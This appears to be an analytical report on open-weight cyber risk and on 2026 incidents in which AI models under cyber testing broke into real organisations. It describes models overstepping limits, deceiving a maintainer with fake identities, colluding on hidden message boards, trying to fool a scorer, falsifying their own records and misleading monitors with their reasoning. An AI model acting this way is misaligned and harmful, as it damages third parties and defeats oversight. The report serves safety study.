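Securing the weights becomes pointless once they are public. The downloaded model still refuses some requests, but OpenAI's own experiment showed that a skilled attacker can remove those refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the larger losses: the developer can no longer detect misuse, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. OpenAI can publish a safer gpt-oss, but nobody has to delete the old one. OpenAI also attached a usage policy to the models, but it has no account to close when someone violates the policy.

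Some of this control passes to other companies. Many people who use an open-weight model rent it from a hosting company, which can run classifiers, keep records and ban customers just as OpenAI does with its closed models. In the model card, OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add such protections themselves. Careful criminals will avoid a host's controls by running the model privately, so those controls can stop only careless ones. Whoever runs the model also decides whether a person oversees it. A bank that uses gpt-oss can require an employee to approve each step, but nobody supervises an attacker who runs it alone.

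Releasing the weights makes outside testing easier in one respect, because researchers can examine them without the developer's permission. AISI notes that some safety research requires this kind of access. But when a tester finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user at once, which nobody can do for copies of gpt-oss already on private machines.

Using a downloaded model to commit a crime, such as breaking into a hospital's network, is just as illegal as using a rented one. But investigators lose a source of evidence, because the developer has no record of what the attacker asked. It is also harder to say what the developer should have done about a user it couldn't see, so a lawsuit against it would probably have to focus on the decision to publish the model and the testing behind that decision.

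Defenses at the target still work fully after a model's weights are released. A patched server resists an exploit regardless of which model wrote it, and an email filter works on messages from any source. Open weights therefore shift much of the work of preventing harm from one developer to millions of potential victims, who vary widely in their ability to do it.

### Is safety a property of the model?

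Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that most of this work belonged outside the model in the first place. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

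Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be ordinary laboratory questions, and about propaganda, where someone can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading part later. In each case the harmful request and the innocent one can be word for word the same, and more careful training will not give the model the context it needs to distinguish them. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Otherwise they want defences placed mainly where attacks arrive, as with email scanners. They also suggest that, if this is right, open and closed releases may not differ much in safety.

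The argument about context is convincing, but this last inference is weaker because someone still has to be able to act on the context. An email provider can check the link, but in other cases the best clue is the pattern of a customer's requests over several weeks, which only the company running the model can see. Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede this. They call query monitoring a notable potential advantage of closed models and explain that it is easier to judge an account from hundreds of requests than to judge each request alone. Publishing the weights removes this safeguard, so their argument supports open release less strongly than it supports not relying on refusals.

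They propose that everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. This would restore some of the oversight lost when weights are published, though not for copies on private machines. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more modestly that some precautions work best in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may belong in the model, since it could still have an effect after the weights are public. But the evidence from gpt-oss is discouraging, because OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data and the model still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable one trained without that cut.

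Narayanan and Kapoor also judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, at least in automated searches for software flaws. They wanted testers to give early warning if models became able to carry out a complex attack from beginning to end, which models can now more or less do.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched a leading closed model until about the eleventh step, then stalled. A GLM-5.2 run cost roughly $46, against $85 for the closed model. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one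 would be harder to attack.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then published them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on a broader index of cyber ability.

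Defenders had less than six months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's finding that a comparable model, GLM-5.3, was available to anyone. Fasano and colleagues point out that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. But attackers can still exploit any flaw that defenders found with Mythos and have not yet fixed.

Businesses have widely adopted open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, customer data can stay on a company's own servers, and no supplier can change or retire the model without warning. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely people use these models.

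These examples come from an investigation published on 20 November by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Their report warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. It says that an attacker could strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, far less than the budget OpenAI had imagined for its attacker. It also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have cut them off.

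The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including requiring a list of the AI models inside a product, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The list would help a company find a model it needed to replace. DoorDash estimates that one such replacement could take six months. These measures mostly address dependence on China and would do little about misuse, because criminals would not disclose which models they use, and an American model with public weights could not be recalled either.

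Keeping gpt-oss closed would probably have prevented little harm, because an attacker in August 2025 could have downloaded Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 instead. Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3 mattered more, because no other open-weight model was as capable in cybersecurity. Waiting longer would have given defenders more time to fix the vulnerabilities they had found, at least until another developer released a similar model.

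## Cyber evaluations at an outside vendor that reached real companies

Developers test their models before deciding whether to release them, and in 2026 some of those tests harmed outsiders. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations when they were supposed to be attacking fictional ones. Irregular, an outside vendor, operated the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

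### The July disclosure

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic started searching old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins. The earliest incidents dated from April, so roughly three months had passed before anyone noticed. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It could reach only two at first, and neither had detected anything.

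The low rate of one in 23,500 is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it is online, because the total presumably includes many runs in which the model never found the open connection.

All three incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, like those OpenAI had used on gpt-oss. In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its fictional target and attacked a real company with nearly the same name. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. All 15 probably belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter the firm's database.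 In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The attacks relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Irregular's sandbox was already open to the outside, so the models did not have to break out of it.

### Why the usual protections were off

Anthropic normally sells Claude with classifiers that block hacking, and they would have prevented all three incidents. When Anthropic later ran its classifiers on the transcripts, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the model was still reading its instructions. Testers switch the classifiers off because a test with them on would end almost immediately, and Anthropic would learn nothing about what the model itself can do. The three models still had the safety training that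 makes them reluctant to do harm.

Switching off the classifiers is reasonable as long as the test environment is sealed. But Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden text. Neither company had checked the network connections carefully enough beforehand, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each of the runs that went wrong involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

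Anthropic explains the weak protection by saying that a practice range of fictional companies looks low-risk because nothing inside it is real. That assumption was fair when models could do little with an open connection. The company's own tests are the best evidence that it was no longer true by 2026.

Keeping the models off the market would not have helped, since a cautious developer would probably run more of these tests.

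### One vendor and four developers

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv company that raised $80 million in 2025. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it ran the environments involved in incidents at all three. Google later became the fourth company with such an incident.

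OpenAI's case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular. An OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. This was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, which did not involve Irregular's environment.

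Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. A person who spoke to Mann for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into a company and changed some of its internal systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case, used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Here too, the fictional target had the name of a real business.

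Google learned of this at the end of July but confirmed it only on 18 September. It had judged that it did not need to tell the public, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). The public therefore heard about one vendor's fault in four instalments over seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that this made a supplier-management problem, one badly configured environment, look like a model-capability problem in which four developers had lost control of four models.

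Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at all four developers came from the same issue. The developers compete with each other and run separate security teams, but they were all affected because they had sent their models to the same vendor. Sharing a vendor also had one advantage, which was that Anthropic's search of its own records led within days to warnings for its rivals, none of which is known to have spotted the problem itself.

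### The British government's incident

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident that did not involve Irregular. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

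AISI had left internet access on so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says its model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

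AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, thanks more to alert people than to any technical barrier.

A mistake in the task description may have contributed. In some runs, it led the model to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted area. But in other runs the model had everything it needed and still misbehaved. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the case also weakens the most natural excuse for the break-ins at Irregular, which is that Claude attacked real systems because Anthropic had told it the internet was unavailable. It is unclear whether the model thought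 the people it was deceiving were part of the test.

### The case that the first review missed

While collecting transcripts for an outside investigation in August, Anthropic found that its July search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic reported in September that these runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it reached the internet, broke into a third party's systems and read one person's personal information.

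The fourth incident is the earliest known break-in. It happened in January, about six months before anyone noticed. It is an odd example of AI recklessness, because this model at first tried to stop.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

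This is much better evidence than the July review provided, but finding four known cases is a weak test of the search. A method that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

### Two failures in the models

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had behaved more or less as intended in a badly built test. In September it withdrew that description, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. After more thorough tests, it identified two failures in the models themselves.

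Anthropic calls the first **biased reasoning**, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Throughout its run, Mythos 5 described the internet as an elaborate simulation. Anthropic showed the responses that the model had received from outside systems, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases.

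The other failure is **recklessness**, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could hurt someone. To test for it, Anthropic edited the evidence the model had seen and reran it from points partway through the transcript. In reruns from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only telling it outright that the host was on the public internet kept it from publishing the package by its original route.

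Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise gave it permission to attack. When researchers asked who had granted that permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

The most encouraging detail from July was Anthropic's report that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped of its own accord. That evidence looks weaker now, because when the company reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5% of the time. Newer models seem to behave better, but their rates of harmful behaviour are still high. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

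Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that check on a model, although researchers usually treat a model's written reasoning as useful for monitoring. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

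### Who was to blame

A Meta spokesperson attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the vendor, as quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular stressed that no model had broken out of a sandbox and that no issues remained open, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the environments had internet access to make them realistic, and that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the tests were meant to be isolated, unless the two sides had different ideas of what they had agreed. Anthropic's July post is consistent with that possibility, since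 it calls the cause both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding.

Irregular ran the environment and, in at least the Opus 4.7 case, chose a supposedly fictional name that was already in real use. It deserves much of the blame for the open connection. But the developers decided to hand over models without classifiers, and they could have insisted on proof that the environment was sealed. Anthropic also wrote the prompts, had the transcripts and supplied the abort command that failed in January. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, took a similar view of Meta in a letter to its chief executive, questioning the company's own containment, its detection of unusual activity and its process for authorising tests with weaker guardrails. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which seems the right attitude for the company that built the model.

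The models' behaviour is harder to judge. Constantin argues that a model attacking targets in what it believes is an exercise is doing what it was told to do. That fits the January incident fairly well but fits Mythos 5 badly, because the model explained away so much evidence to the contrary. A sealed network would have prevented every break-in at Irregular whatever the models were inclined to do, so the network configuration was the more decisive cause. But networks will be left open again, and the amount of harm will then depend on how the model behaves.

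The developer also bears responsibility for that behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Employees found the version without this training much more usable, and Anthropic released it despite its slightly lower alignment scores. Anthropic now says that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

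### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents. Before resuming them, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it follows internally too:

1. **Seal the environment.** The test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself. The keys that give access to the model stay outside the sandbox. The tester verifies all this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted area.
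2. **Try to break out first.** The model looks for flaws in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally this happens inside a second sandbox.
3. **Check that the task is solvable.** A model with an unreachable target tends to look for other ways to finish.
4. **State the limits as instructions.** The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It says "You should not access the internet", because the statement "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.
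5. **Watch the run live.** A monitor that knows the limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model crosses a limit, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Changing the wording in the fourth step is an easy improvement. If the network is open by mistake, a false claim gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds there as fake, while an instruction still applies.

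The table gives a rough judgement of whether each practice would have prevented each incident. It combines the first two steps, since both would have revealed an open connection.

| Incident | Sealed and tested environment | Solvable task | Limits as instructions | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, January | Yes | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Possibly | Probably | Yes |
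| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
| Internal research model | Yes | Probably | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google models at Irregular | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| AISI's runs | Only if AISI had given up internet access | In some runs | Partly | Probably |

Sealing the environment would have prevented everything that happened at Irregular. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the fault quickly, since Mythos 5 reached the internet on the 30th of its 1,881 actions. Checking the task beforehand would not have helped in January, because the model broke its own target after the run had started, and that case needed a working abort command.

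Written limits have worked the least consistently. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 attacked or browsed the real company's site about 69% of the time, and a note saying access was prohibited cut this to zero. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A model may stop following an instruction at the top of its prompt during a run of nearly two thousand actions, although reading it at the start might keep the model from targeting a real company in the first place.

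Live monitoring matters most for AISI, which has the strongest reason to keep some internet access because it wants realistic tests. Its existing alarm picked up unusual traffic only after days of activity. AISI is now building monitors that can block actions as they happen, and finer controls on what a model can reach online. These monitors should judge a model's actions separately from its explanations, or a model like Mythos 5 may persuade them to allow harmful actions.

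Anthropic's list also omits a check that invented companies don't share names with real ones, even though models from at least three of the four developers attacked businesses that shared names with fictional targets. Testers could search for each name, or use web addresses ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

### Attacks on METR

These practices are meant to keep a model from escaping a test. Evaluators also have to protect their own systems from intruders, because they hold access that most customers never receive. METR has keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, and sometimes knows about a developer's training methods, release dates and internal incidents. Anthropic and AISI asked METR to independently review their incidents. On 31 August, METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own.

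In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. The researcher had built the app with AI-written code, and a flaw in it disabled the login without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an API key by asking one of the agents for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work also uses huge amounts of credit. The models' developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

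In early May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching its database. A bug in the tool made unpublished results accessible, and some of these came from sensitive models and should not have been in that database. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers had probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

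METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident and calls both near misses. It has since hired a security lead, moved its public services onto separate infrastructure and added spending alerts to keys where it can. An initial scan of its own evaluations found no sign that its agents had attacked outsiders.

The stolen key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. If the researcher had been working with unreleased models, the same mistake could have given the attacker three weeks of access to a model without classifiers, longer than the Discord group had with Mythos Preview. Keeping keys outside the agent's environment, as Anthropic now asks, would have stopped the agent from handing one over, but the attacker would still have been on the server, where they had also installed a way to get back in.

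## The Hugging Face intrusion and the six-day outside investigation

Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July 2026 because OpenAI had just admitted to a larger incident of its own. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI models in internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's test environment, not through a connection left open by mistake, as at Irregular. People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs since late May and could have stopped the tests on several occasions, so this is mainly a case about human oversight.

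### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises in which a model must use a specified flaw in a program to reach hidden text, called the flag. OpenAI gave each exercise to an AI agent, a model working on its own with software tools, and intended the agents to work in isolation from each other. But about 1,200 of them made contact through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

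About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model with its cybersecurity classifiers switched off for the test. A stricter release decision would therefore have made little difference.

Many of the exercises may have no solution. 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the search for solutions as a motive. If METR and Redwood are right, hiding the solutions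 better would do little to prevent a repeat, because the agents already had the flags.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own report, adds that the agents reached five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

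### The warnings that OpenAI had

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The report contains an unusually detailed record of the alarms but not the names of the people involved.

| Date | Warning | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | An internal team | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
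| 5 July | An internal service failed under heavy agent activity | Incident responders | They found that agents had taken it over, then repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Security staff | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

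The alert of 27 June was probably the best opportunity. It came two weeks before the attack, and the responders understood much of what they saw, including that the agents were using an improvised message board and trying to move through the network. OpenAI does not explain why the responders let the run continue. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm can look like a sign that the test is working.

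Staff responded more vigorously to the 5 July outage but addressed the wrong problem. They rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses, withdrew the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps were sensible for a broken service, but they left the models that had broken it unchanged. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had built a new message board and reached the internet again.

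OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet the late-May team had seen one, and the on-call responders had identified one eight days before the outage. People at OpenAI therefore had the information, but those deciding whether to restart the tests did not. In its technical report, the company says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account from the same day, says "should have", which seems more accurate.

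The timing may also have hurt the response. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the attack. Agents work at the same speed on weekends, but companies usually have fewer people available to interpret an alarm.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that would probably have helped. It already used them to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tuned the monitors after studying this incident, so the result probably overstates how well they work. A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the responders on 27 June did not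 act on the alert they had.

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted addresses that problem better, because it makes a pause the default after the most serious alerts. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had established that it was dangerous.

### What ended the attack

Hugging Face itself ended the attack on its systems. The company reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses AI to separate security signals from everyday noise, and that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The detection came later than it should have. According to noze, several of the company's security tools had picked up parts of the attack while it was under way, but nobody had connected these detections or raised their priority. The security team cut off network access on 13 July, and the intruders' last recorded action came that afternoon. Hugging Face has since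 changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 actions to analyse, but commercial AI models often refused to help. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. OpenAI could switch off its own models' classifiers to test the models, but Hugging Face, which those models had attacked, could not get past Anthropic's safeguards. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This shows a real drawback of strict safeguards and is a good example of how open weights can help a defender.

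Many of the agents had already stopped by then. METR and Redwood found that a large share of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, but could not establish why. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have ended them because of the attack, since nobody there knew about it.

OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on a Hugging Face machine. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

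Meanwhile, agents had begun attacking OpenAI's internal network. The 19 July alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come more than two hours before they read the secrets. The new rule might not have led to one, because it applies only to the most serious alerts, and this one initially indicated only unusual activity.

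Shutting down the models took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but it then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July. Because it can't stop models it doesn't know are running, OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop tests by type of agent or task.

Some agents recognised they had no permission to attack a real company, and a few refused to take part. An agent's request for approval is useful only if it reaches a person. One agent hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, then treated this as authorisation and carried on.

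### How the outside investigation worked

OpenAI let three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spend six days at its offices while its own inquiry was still going on. The plan was for one two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August, after they raised questions about how it had put the data together and pointed out gaps.

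The extra visits greatly improved the investigation, which would have missed one of the main organisers if it had lasted only two days. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, based on a simpler search for agents that had dealt with the main message board. That brought the total to about 1,300, all with the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

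The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them everything. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check because it does not rely on OpenAI's assurance that the records were complete. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not detect anything missing from both.

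Three people could not have read all the evidence in six days. METR says most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At an average of two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would total 2.6 billion, and someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 16 years. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no fee but accepted computing credits for this work, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

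The credits gave the investigators little incentive to write a favourable report, since they spent them on the investigation. The choice of model is a bigger concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped sort the evidence and was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR raises this concern itself. It found no case of the model lying, but cannot rule it out. It did find plain errors, such as an analysis that left out a large amount of data, and a tendency to adopt the point of view of the agents under review. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysing model did not make clear that this was deceptive.

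The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions in about 7% of them. The cases investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

### What the terms left out

OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, concerning:

- which models were involved
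- their instructions
- the sequence of their actions
- their reasoning
- whether they concealed what they did
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed

OpenAI asked for the last of these questions. The other six closely resemble questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before the agreement, so OpenAI did not dictate the whole list.

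More importantly, the investigators could not examine the warnings in May or the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. Their scope also excluded how the behaviour developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate.

METR and Redwood therefore investigated the agents' conduct but not the staff's. Their agreed questions did not cover the 27 June decision to let the tests run, although it fell within the agreed dates. The only public account of who saw each alert comes from OpenAI, and the investigators neither checked it nor saw it before publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. METR and Redwood did describe the instructions, which told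 the agents to use only the intended flaw.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the outsiders' report before publication. It had agreed in advance only that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work. METR and Redwood quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning in a private version. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort and is a useful protection, because it would be awkward for investigators to sign if a company had removed key findings.

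OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, the investigators say METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outside investigators after a serious incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

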